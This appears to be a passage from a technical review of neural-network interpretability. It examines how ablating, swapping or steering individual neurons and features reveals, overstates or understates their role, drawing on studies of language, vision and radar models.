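Much larger models also have sets of neurons with strong and specific effects, at least when researchers choose the neurons by their estimated effect. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

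Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. As in the agreement experiment, Han and colleagues multiplied each neuron's change in activation between the two problems by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

They then changed these neurons while the model worked on a different task. They gave each neuron the value it would have had on the other problem of the pair, rather than setting it to zero. For example, when the model was completing "The keys on the table", they gave the neurons their values from "The key on the table". The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

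| Neurons chosen for a task in | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The effects were quite specific in all four domains, and most specific for language. Disrupting the language neurons left the models' reasoning largely intact but caused grammatical errors. When the physical-reasoning neurons were disrupted, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

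Swapping values does more than remove information, because the new values favour the wrong answer. That could make the neurons look more important than they are. However, Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the values with averages or zeros.

Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary, such as names of materials in the physical tasks, so the neurons might only be responding to certain words. To check this, Han and colleagues compared the larger models with GPT-2, which can represent such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the neurons with the largest estimated effects separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The separation in the larger models therefore seems to depend on their ability to solve the problems.

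The label "language neurons" may be too broad, though. Five of the eight language tasks test some form of agreement, and three of those five involve choosing between a singular and a plural noun after words like "this" and "these". Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share many more units with each other than with other grammatical contrasts. Some of the 20.4% could therefore reflect neurons for agreement rather than for language in general. The three noun tasks cannot explain all of it. The 20.4% is an average over 56 pairs, each matching a task used to choose neurons with a different language task used to test them, and only six pairs consist of two noun tasks. Even a 100% fall in accuracy in those six would account for only about half of the average loss.

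## Selective units whose manipulation changes little

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, so one would expect changing those neurons to matter. Results are more mixed for units chosen only for what they respond to. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, changing units with clear and specific responses had almost no effect, or the opposite effect to the one those responses suggested.

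### Neurons that track noise

Radar satellites can record the ground at night and through cloud, but their images contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a random factor. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, looked for neurons that respond to this noise in SARMAE, a transformer trained on radar images. In their tests, SARMAE received 49 of an image's 196 patches and had to reconstruct the rest.

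The scenes were artificial, so the correct reconstruction was known. The score was the correlation between the reconstructed patches and the true ones. In one set of 72 scenes, it averaged 0.951 for clean images and 0.678 for images with speckle.

Singh and Krishna identified 38 neurons that were selective for speckle among the strongest responders of the model's 36,864 neurons. These neurons respond mostly to the distribution of the noise's brightness values. Speckle makes a few pixels very dark, so this distribution is lopsided. Of the 38 neurons, 37 responded more strongly to real speckle, and to another texture that the researchers had given the same distribution, than to textures with a symmetric or mirrored distribution.

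If these neurons were responsible for the damage to the reconstruction, correcting them should repair some of it. Singh and Krishna ran the model on a noisy image but gave the chosen neurons the values they had on the clean version. They then calculated how much of the lost correlation came back:

recovery = (restored − noisy) / (clean − noisy)

Correcting the 36 neurons that stayed selective when the model received only part of the image made the reconstruction slightly worse (a recovery of −2.5%). Correcting a separate set of 64 first-layer neurons, chosen by their estimated effect on the score, gave a recovery of 44.1% on new scenes. In the 72 scenes above, correcting these 64 raised the correlation from 0.678 to 0.801, a recovery of 45% (0.123 / 0.273).

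The comparison is slightly biased against the selective neurons because they are spread over all twelve layers, and corrections have the largest effect in the first. But the result was similar when Singh and Krishna left out the first layer and compared equal numbers of neurons. Neurons chosen by effect recovered 18.8%, while those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

The 64 useful neurons seem to carry information about the scene. When Singh and Krishna set them to their values from a different clean scene, recovery was −20.2%, even though these changes were no larger than the ones that had helped.

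The correction might have worked indirectly, by changing the speckle-selective neurons in later layers. To check, the researchers corrected the 64 neurons while holding the 36 selective neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. Holding part of the signal in three attention heads near the start of the decoder, which produces the final image, removed 37.4% of the improvement.

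Holding a neuron at its noisy value keeps it from changing but doesn't remove it, so the network may still use the speckle-selective neurons in some way. SARMAE was trained with simulated speckle and may have learned to measure the noise to compensate for it. If so, giving these neurons their clean values would make the later layers compensate too little, which would explain the slight harm. This is a guess, but it shows how changing a unit that responds to a problem could fail to fix the problem.

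### One unit among many carriers

In other cases, the network depends on the information in a selective unit but hardly depends on the unit itself. The clearest example is a transformer with 125 million weights that Oskin (2026) trained in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*. Alongside ordinary neurons, each feed-forward layer has units that combine two values, A and B, each between 0 and 1. These units compute A × B, which means "A and B", and A × (1 − B), which means "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the results are 0.18 and 0.72.

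This design makes a few units easy to interpret. One unit in the first layer separates commas and common words such as "the" from content words such as "Nintendo". But when Oskin removed its output, the model's predictions changed by less than 0.001 nats.

A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. An increase of 0.001 nats multiplies p by e^(−0.001), or about 0.999, which would lower a probability of 20% to 19.98%.

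Oskin then removed the whole direction that separates function words from content words, instead of the one unit. The loss rose 148 times as much as it did after removing a random direction of the same length. The ratio was 228 for another readable unit, which responds to sentence boundaries.

Oskin describes the small effect of ablating a single selective unit as "redundancy, not irrelevance". If 50 units each add 1 along the same direction, ablating one unit leaves 98% of the signal, while removing the direction leaves none.

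Ablating whole groups of logical units also revealed redundancy between layers. Removing them from the first layer alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats, equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct token by about nine. Removing them from each of the other eleven layers separately had little effect, with the eleven increases adding up to about 1.3 nats. But removing them from all twelve layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, 2.9 more than removing them from the first layer alone, so the later layers are evidently partly redundant with one another.

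Donnelly and Roegiest had found redundant information about sentiment in an LSTM, but they only trained classifiers on its units. Oskin's experiment is better evidence about what a network uses because it changes the running model. However, the figure of 148 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the damage was, and removing a random direction may do almost no damage. Removing a direction with a lot of activity along it would also do more damage than removing one with little, whatever the two represented.

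The location of the damage is more specific evidence. For one direction, the damage was concentrated at function words by a factor of 1.6, and for the other, at sentence boundaries by a factor of 4.2. These results all come from a single training run of one small model.

### Agent neurons in small and larger models

If larger networks have more redundancy, removing the same kind of selective neuron should affect them less. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found some evidence of this for neurons that respond to the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action).

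Four small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles answered questions such as "Who took a walk?" about a sentence like "The dog took a long walk in the park". The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's answer that is correct and the share of the correct answer that the model includes. If the correct answer is "the dog", answering "the dog took" gives 2/3 for the first and 1 for the second, so F1 is 0.8.

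To find selective neurons, Griffiths and Musolesi looked for patterns of activity that separated the roles in a sentence, then took the neurons with the largest weights in those patterns. They set the agent neurons' weights to zero, trained the model to answer questions and measured its F1 on questions about agents.

| Model size, excluding embeddings | Agent F1 with all neurons | Agent F1 without agent neurons | Change in points |
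|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million weights | 2.9% | 0.0% | −2.9 |
| 3.2 million | 13.4% | 11.5% | −1.9 |
| 18.9 million | 12.5% | 14.4% | +1.9 |
| 56.7 million | 9.6% | 24.0% | +14.4 |

Removing the neurons hurt the two smallest models and helped the two largest. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models develop redundant representations of agents, or ones that interfere with each other. Redundancy could explain why removing the neurons does no harm, but an improvement of 14.4 points would need something like interference to explain it.

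These numbers are weak evidence for either. Each comes from a single training run. The scores are all close to multiples of 1/104, which suggests that the test contained about 104 questions about agents. If so, the changes in the three smaller models are two or three questions each. The largest model also started from a lower score than two of the smaller ones, although it had the best F1 across all kinds of questions in the main experiment (65.8%). Its large gain may therefore be due more to a poor starting point than to the neurons.

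Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test five times on existing models, this time removing the neurons without further training. In GPT-2, removing the agent neurons lowered agent F1 by 9.4 points in the smaller version and 0.8 in the larger. In Pythia, the change went from −8.3 points at 70 million weights to −1.5 at 160 million and +0.5 at 410 million, where the uncertainty was larger than the effect. Removing random neurons changed the score by at most 0.4 points. The harm therefore seems to fade as models grow, but removing agent neurons doesn't clearly improve the score.

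The method may explain part of the fading. Griffiths and Musolesi selected at most 20 neurons per layer across all roles, which is 3.9% of a layer in their smallest model and 0.7% in their largest. The trend also does not hold for every role. Removing neurons selective for time expressions, such as "yesterday", lowered F1 on questions about time by 0.5 points in the smaller GPT-2 and by 3.9 points in the larger one.

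### Responding to a concept and producing it

Strengthening a unit that responds to a concept often fails to make the model produce that concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) showed why in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each feature is one of these directions, not a unit of the model, but the same distinction between responding to a concept and producing it applies.

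For each feature, Arad and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that its direction would favour most if it were passed straight to the model's output. They then calculated two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on the list. If 15 out of 20 are, the score is 0.75.
- The output score measures how much the probability of the list's highest-ranked token rises when the feature is greatly strengthened on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"). It also gives a little weight to the token's rank.

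Among 100 features scored from each layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features had high scores on both.

One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Strengthening it moderately didn't make the model write about anything primary, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

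The first feature seems to represent the word the model has just read, so strengthening it changes the prediction as reading that word would. Some features with high scores on both behave similarly. For example, strengthening one whose direction most favours "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts good steering by counting how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in short generated texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Some of this improvement comes from choosing features in late layers, since choosing by layer alone gave an average of about 0.8.

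This test is partly circular because the same list of tokens determines both the output score and the measure of success. Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model judges whether a text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The filtered averages leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07.

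A single unit can also respond strongly to some tokens while its output weights favour another. In a variant of Oskin's model, some units can carry a response over from one token to the next. One of them averages between 0.55 and 0.64 on "more" and "less" but only 0.05 on "than", yet its output weights favour "than". A search for "than" units based on their responses would miss it. Oskin inferred the unit's effect from its weights, without changing its value.

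### Ranking units by activity or by effect

The gap also affects which units a researcher finds. In ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues had more success choosing channels by their contribution to the answer than by their activity. The two methods differed more sharply in the late layers of a vision transformer.

The researchers treated each position in the running list of numbers for an image patch as a unit. For each class, they selected one group of positions by their activity and another by their contributions. They then removed each group and compared the accuracy lost on that class with the loss on a randomly chosen other class.

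In the deeper half of the network, removing groups of positions identified by their activity hurt other classes more than the class they tracked. Activity matched the classes more closely with depth, but the most active positions no longer drove the classification. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of them work against the class they represent, much as some neurons in the visual system suppress the feature they respond to. Removing the groups identified by their contributions did mainly hurt their own class. These results are weak evidence about any single unit, because they concern groups of positions and each trial used only ten classes with ten images per class.

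Choosing neurons by their effect doesn't always find the more specific ones. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for Chinese and English neurons in 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. They removed the top-ranked neurons for one language and checked whether the loss rose more on that language than on the other.

When they ranked neurons by estimated effect, removing the Chinese neurons did significantly more harm to Chinese in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons did significantly more harm to English in only five. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by the difference in activity between the languages. Removing the neurons chosen this way did significantly more harm to the matching language in seven models for Chinese and seven for English.

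One possible reason is that the neurons with the largest effect on English text also matter for Chinese, so removing them harms both. Neurons that are much more active on English might have smaller effects but matter less for Chinese. The test used only 12 sentences per language, so some of the differences between models may be noise. Still, using only one ranking could have led to a misleading conclusion about which languages have their own neurons.

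Wu and colleagues also tried to steer with single neurons, but clamping the neurons most selective for a concept made the text worse instead of turning it to the concept. A direction built from many units worked much better. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a "Paris" direction a fifth the size of the running sum moved an everyday story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. When the direction was about a third the size of the sum, the model just repeated "Paris" and "France".

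The single neurons may have failed because of the values used, since Liu found that a neuron can switch a model's behaviour at one strength and break the text at another. The neurons may also have been less selective than they seemed. Wu and colleagues measured selectivity as the gap between a neuron's activation on the concept and on other text, relative to its usual variation. In one model, this measure was about 6 on the sentences used to choose the neurons but only about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, the best neuron scored lower on new sentences than neurons chosen for made-up concepts. These best neurons probably matched the first sentences by chance, so there is little reason to expect them to control anything.

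## What an intervention on a unit can and cannot show

Researchers can test what a unit does by changing its value and watching the output, but the result can overstate or understate the unit's importance. Most of the problems that cause these errors have a known remedy.

### Choosing units by response or by effect

To measure how well selectivity predicts a unit's effect on a network, researchers need to start with the units that respond to a concept and count how many have a large effect. Starting with the units that have the largest effect can give a very different impression. Suppose that in one layer 50 units respond mainly to beds, 10 units have a large effect on the recognition of bedrooms, and 8 units do both. Then 80% of the units with a large effect are selective for beds, but only 16% of the selective units have a large effect.

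The main experiments differ in this choice, in how many units they changed at once and in what they scored:

| Experiment | Choice of units | Units changed at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues, three classifiers | Every unit, compared by selectivity | 1 | Test loss over all classes |
| *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* | Every unit, compared by selectivity | 1 | Overall accuracy and largest class drop |
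| Lakretz and colleagues, verb agreement | Every unit | 1 | Accuracy for each kind of sentence |
| Radford and colleagues, sentiment | Response | 1 | None (sample texts) |
| Wu and colleagues, grey hair and smiles | Response | 1 | Visible change in the face |
| Bau and colleagues, trees, 2020 | Response | 20 | Tree pixels |
| Singh and Krishna, speckle | Response | 36 | Quality of the reconstruction |
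| Bau and colleagues, doors, 2018 | Effect | 20 | Whether a door appears |
| Bau and colleagues, ski resorts, 2020 | Effect | 4 or 20 | Balanced accuracy on the class |
| Arora and colleagues, state capitals | Estimated effect | 1 | Probability of each answer |

Choosing units by their effect also carries the risk that the measured effect is partly luck. This is an example of what *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis, or "double dipping". The remedy is to measure the effect on new examples, as Bau and colleagues did for ski resorts.

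Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, combined this remedy with two more controls. They studied five language models on six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they identified the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect, and they kept the neurons that made this list for at least half of the examples. They then set these neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of the same size and with the sets chosen for the other five tasks.

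Removing a task's own set of neurons damaged that task far more than removing another task's set, so the neurons passed the test. Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, which Li and Subramani chose in the same way, did not pass. Removing them usually did more harm than removing random components, but with one method of estimating effects, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing the other tasks' sets. If Li and Subramani had compared only with random components, these heads and blocks would have looked specific to the task, even though the model needs them for almost everything.

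Even the neuron sets are incomplete. A task's set typically contained only about 4% of the neurons on the list for any one example. The two methods of estimating effects also selected largely different neurons, with an intersection over union of 0.16. Two sets of 100 neurons would have that value if they shared about 28.

### The largest of many drops

Testing every unit avoids the problem of choosing units in advance, but the results are still selected if the researcher reports only the class whose performance dropped most.

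An invented example shows how much chance alone can inflate that class's drop. A test set has 200 photographs of each of 365 classes, as in the Places experiments. Ablating an unimportant unit changes the answer from right to wrong on a random 2% of photographs and from wrong to right on another 2%, so the average change for a class is zero. Each photograph adds 0.04 to the variance, so the variance for a class is 200 × 0.04 = 8. The standard deviation is √8, or about 2.8 photographs, which is 1.4 percentage points. The largest of 365 such changes is typically about three standard deviations, so the worst class would lose about 4 points by chance.

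With this much noise, a largest drop of 4 points would be no evidence that the unit matters to any class. "Youth hostel" lost 23 points without the bed unit, which is about 16 standard deviations and far more than chance would produce, even allowing for the bed unit being a hand-picked example. AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 units, which gives 93,440 combinations of unit and class, and the largest drop expected by chance among them would be six or seven points.

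The 2% is a guess, though, and the conclusion is less secure for smaller drops. If 8% of answers flipped each way, the standard deviation would double and the worst class would typically lose about 8 points, close to the 10 points that more than half the conv5 units exceeded. Random flips should produce gains as large as the losses, but Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains, which suggests that noise accounts for little of the damage they measured. Noise is a bigger problem with small test sets. With ImageNet's 50 photographs per class and 1,000 classes, the worst class would lose about 10 points if 2% of answers flipped each way.

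A researcher can remove the inflation by using half of the photographs to find the class with the largest drop and the other half to measure that class's drop. Comparing units with randomly rotated directions also helps, because chance inflates the largest drop for a random direction in the same way.

Testing many units without correcting for the number of tests can produce false positives. If 512 units have nothing to do with the sentiment of a text, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will still flag about 26 of them. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated this error by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis, which tested many places in the brain without correction, found "significant" activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. An uncorrected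 analysis still found activations that correlated with the sentiment of film reviews.

A correction for the number of tests removes those correlations. But a classifier trained on the random model's activations could also predict sentiment to some extent, because even random weights pass on information about the input. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results. For selective units, this would show how many pass the selectivity threshold before any training.

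### The value that replaces a unit

Holding a unit at a fixed value deletes the information it carried, but the replacement value can also mislead the later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this harm "spoofing". Suppose a researcher ablates a bed unit on a photograph of a street by giving it the value it had on another, randomly chosen photograph. If that photograph shows a bedroom, the later layers receive a false signal that there is a bed in the street. They may then process the street as a bedroom, or the signal may conflict with those of other units in a way that never happened during training.

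To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component held at a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over inputs. The best constant is the same for every input, so it carries no more information about the input than zero does. If zero does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. Any excess damage from values taken from random inputs must also come from spoofing. Their damage is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

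Li and Janson tested this on the smallest GPT-2, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using values from random inputs and 33.0% as much as using the average. Most of these components' apparent importance therefore came from the choice of replacement value. Spoofing might matter less for single neurons, which are much smaller, but the result is a good reason to distrust the exact size of any drop.

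Zero can also be a meaningful value. The singular unit in Lakretz and colleagues' network is normally close to zero when the subject is plural. Ablating the unit by holding it at zero may therefore both remove the information that "boy" is singular and give the rest of the network some evidence that the subject is plural.

Whether zero or the average does less damage as a replacement depends on the network. Zero did less damage in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, but researchers usually find the opposite in language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero too aggressive, because the researchers had to keep more of the model to preserve its performance when they used zeros. A likely reason is that an attention head, unlike many units in a classifier, almost never adds exactly zero to the running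 sum, so training has not prepared the later layers for that.

The obvious control is to repeat the experiment with a different value. Li and Subramani did this, using averages instead of zeros, and reached the same conclusions. For insertion and steering, it helps to keep the value within the range that the unit reaches by itself, since Morcos and colleagues expect values that a unit almost never takes to cause drastic damage.

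### Compensation by later layers

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance. Later layers can also hide it by changing what they do to compensate when the unit is removed.

In a transformer, one can calculate a part's direct effect, which is how much its own addition to the running sum raises the score of the model's answer. If nothing else changed, removing the part would lower the score by exactly this amount, but one might expect a larger drop because later layers also lose an input they use.

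In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers can partly compensate when an earlier one is disrupted. They gave a language model with 7 billion weights 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. The score of the top answer often fell by less than the layer's direct effect, because a later attention layer contributed more than before and some feed-forward layers that normally lower that score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, which other researchers had suggested teaches networks to compensate in this way.

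Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. If, for example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose when a head was removed.

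Some of this "repair" is a side effect of the rescaling that the model applies before computing its output. Removing a head usually makes the running sum smaller, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions. If the sum's size falls from 10 to 9.5, they grow by about 5%, which would raise a score of 12 by about 0.6. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they treat this figure as rough.

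Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In one test on Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Such a neuron responds to other components of the model, so it may not match any concept in the text.

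This cancelling also happens when nothing is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the running sum. Cosine similarity is 1 for additions that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, which means that if both additions are the same size, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest this is one reason steering often requires very large changes.

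A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that a part does nothing. McGrath and colleagues apply this to the 2018 result on selectivity, arguing that important components may be the ones a network can best do without. That is possible, but none of these experiments removed a single neuron, and none used an image classifier. Compensation is also usually partial, so it would more often shrink a large effect than erase it.

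To test for compensation in a transformer, a researcher can remove a part while holding the later layers at their original values, which leaves only the part's direct effect. This does not work in a classifier such as AlexNet, where a unit in an early layer can influence the answer only through the later layers, so the researcher has to remove the suspected replacements as well. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed units and connections, both singly and several at a time, from a small network that plays an arcade game. Testing every combination is much harder in a larger network, because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and vastly more groups of three or more.

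### From damage to function

Even if removing a part reliably stops one behaviour and leaves others intact, that doesn't show what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to the processor of an early Atari game console, a chip that engineers understand completely.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502 chip, removed each one in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and in some cases only one game.

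The chip's transistors make up general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong, of the three games tested, is not specific to that game. A game fails if it needs the missing part while starting up, and a fourth game might need the same part. Measuring responses was no more reliable. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been doing only one thing, such as repeating the same calculation.

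The same mistake is easy to make with the units of a classifier. Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to trade signs, and someone who looked only at the resulting damage could call it an "ambulance unit". Knowing both what the unit responds to and what its removal damages leads to a better description than knowing either alone.

An intervention that adds something to the output is stronger evidence of what a unit does than one that removes something. A behaviour can stop for many reasons (cutting the power would stop all three games), but an intervention is much less likely to produce a specific behaviour by accident. Forcing on the door units makes the network draw a door that suits the building, whereas we wouldn't expect a chip running Pitfall to display Donkey Kong because one transistor was stuck on. Changing a unit's activation gradually is informative for a similar reason.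 When Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of the state-capital neuron, the model moved between two sensible answers, "Austin" and "Texas". A damaged model would be more likely to produce nonsense.

Insertion can show that a unit triggers an output, but not that the unit stores the information needed to produce it. The neurons that trigger memorized pictures in Stable Diffusion don't seem to store them, because the model can still produce the pictures by other routes when those neurons are off.

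Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, praise the GAN experiments for testing whether changing certain units would change certain objects in the picture. Morcos had led the 2018 study that cast doubt on selective units. For classifiers, they propose a test whose result could count for or against the importance of individual neurons. If a network needs individual neurons that respond to curves, ablating them should lower accuracy on round objects, and ablating the most selective ones should lower it most. If the network relies more on curve information spread across many neurons, removing the combined direction should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

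Testing a unit in different contexts can also separate a real function from a misleading label. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" doesn't help predict which other games would fail, whereas Lakretz and colleagues' account of the number units correctly predicted that the network would have trouble keeping track of two subjects at once.

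## Reconciling targeted effects with weak average effects

The reports of severe damage and of negligible damage come largely from the same kind of ablation, scored by accuracy on a single class or by overall accuracy. Removing AlexNet's waterfall unit lowered its accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points, but overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so that drop lowers it by only 50 / 365 = 0.14 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by half a point therefore ranks far above the waterfall unit when units are ranked by their effect on overall accuracy.

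More generally, with C classes, losing D points on one class does less overall damage than losing more than D / C points on every class. For a 50-point loss, that threshold is 5 points with ten classes, 0.14 with 365, and 0.05 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing the bed unit lowered accuracy by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 points on "bedroom". Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by 38 / 365 = 0.10 points, about half of the reported 0.2-point drop. Accuracy on the other 363 classes fell by about 0.1 points on average. The two classes' share is approximate because Zhou and colleagues give overall accuracy to one decimal place. The true drop could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the two classes could account for anywhere from a third of it to all of it.

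High selectivity also limits how much a unit's removal can reduce overall accuracy. Removing a unit that is active for only one of the 365 Places classes can lower overall accuracy by at most 100 / 365 = 0.27 points, a limit that doesn't apply to units active for many classes. Few units are that selective, but the limit helps explain why, on Places, ablating more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less.

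Even when effects are scored by class, however, selectivity is not a strong predictor. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review co-written by two of the researchers behind the 2018 selectivity study, cites the class-by-class experiment and gives the strength of the correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop as about 0.22. A rank correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in the units' ranks. The review calls the correlation relatively weak, which seems fairer than Zhou and colleagues' description of the link as particularly strong. It also reports that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant.

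### What averaging cannot explain

With only ten classes, a loss of accuracy on one class affects the average much more. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 photographs of each class, so a 50-point loss on one class adds 500 errors among 10,000 photographs, which lowers overall accuracy by 5 points.

Morcos and colleagues measured the damage by test loss, which would also have revealed such a unit. If an ablation cut the probability of the correct class from 80% to 0.8% on every photograph of one class, the loss on those photographs would rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, and the average loss over all ten classes would rise by 0.46.

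If the selective units in the CIFAR-10 network had been as important to their classes as the waterfall unit was to "waterfall", they would have ranked among the most damaging to remove. Instead, removing more selective units tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428). Averaging cannot explain that result, but several other factors might.

A network with few classes has more room for redundant units. The last three convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 network have 512 feature maps each, or about 51 per class. The conv5 layer of AlexNet has 256 units for 365 classes, or less than one per class. This ratio gives only a rough idea of how many units could carry the same information, because networks don't divide their units among classes in this way.

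*UnAct* provides some evidence for this from another network, a ResNet-18 whose last block has 512 channels. For each class, the paper looked at the most active quarter of the channels.

| Classes sharing the 512 channels | Mean selectivity of the chosen quarter | Share of the class's activation in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.574 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 0.414 | 74.6% |
| 100 | 0.298 | 64.0% |

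With ten classes, the channels most active for a class are quite selective, but there are many of them. To make the network forget one class, the method weakens about 1% of the channels (five or six) in each of 20 rounds. A single round at this setting does not remove the class, partly because a connection that skips the edited layers still carries some of the signal. The number of rounds therefore overstates how redundant the channels are.

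Redundancy can explain why removing a selective unit does little damage. It can explain a negative correlation between selectivity and damage only if selective units are also more redundant than unselective ones. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, using an indirect measure.

A unit can be selective for an object or part that several classes share without being selective for any one class. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit that responds equally to all six, perhaps because it detects fur or legs, and not to the other four has a class selectivity index of only 0.29. If removing it lowers accuracy on each animal class by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by 6 points. Removing a unit that responds only to frogs, with an index of 1, might lower accuracy on "frog" by 50 points and overall accuracy by 5. Removing the less class-selective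 unit then reduces overall accuracy more, even though that unit also responds to something specific.

Shared parts are at most a partial explanation for the CIFAR-10 results. If they were the whole explanation, mutual information should have predicted the damage better than selectivity did, because the animal unit would carry about twice as much information about the class as the frog unit. But mutual information was also a poor predictor. Shared parts matter more in scene classifiers, where a unit for snow or beds can help identify several kinds of scene.

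The convolutional networks in the 2018 study used batch normalization, which makes a network less dependent on individual units. This would weaken any positive relation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by ablating it, but there is no obvious reason it would reverse that relation.

Combining early and late layers can by itself produce a negative correlation, because of Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues give an example from a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST with dropout. When they removed the units with the least information about the class, nearly all came from the first layer. Accuracy collapsed as the number removed approached 100, because the second layer had lost its inputs.

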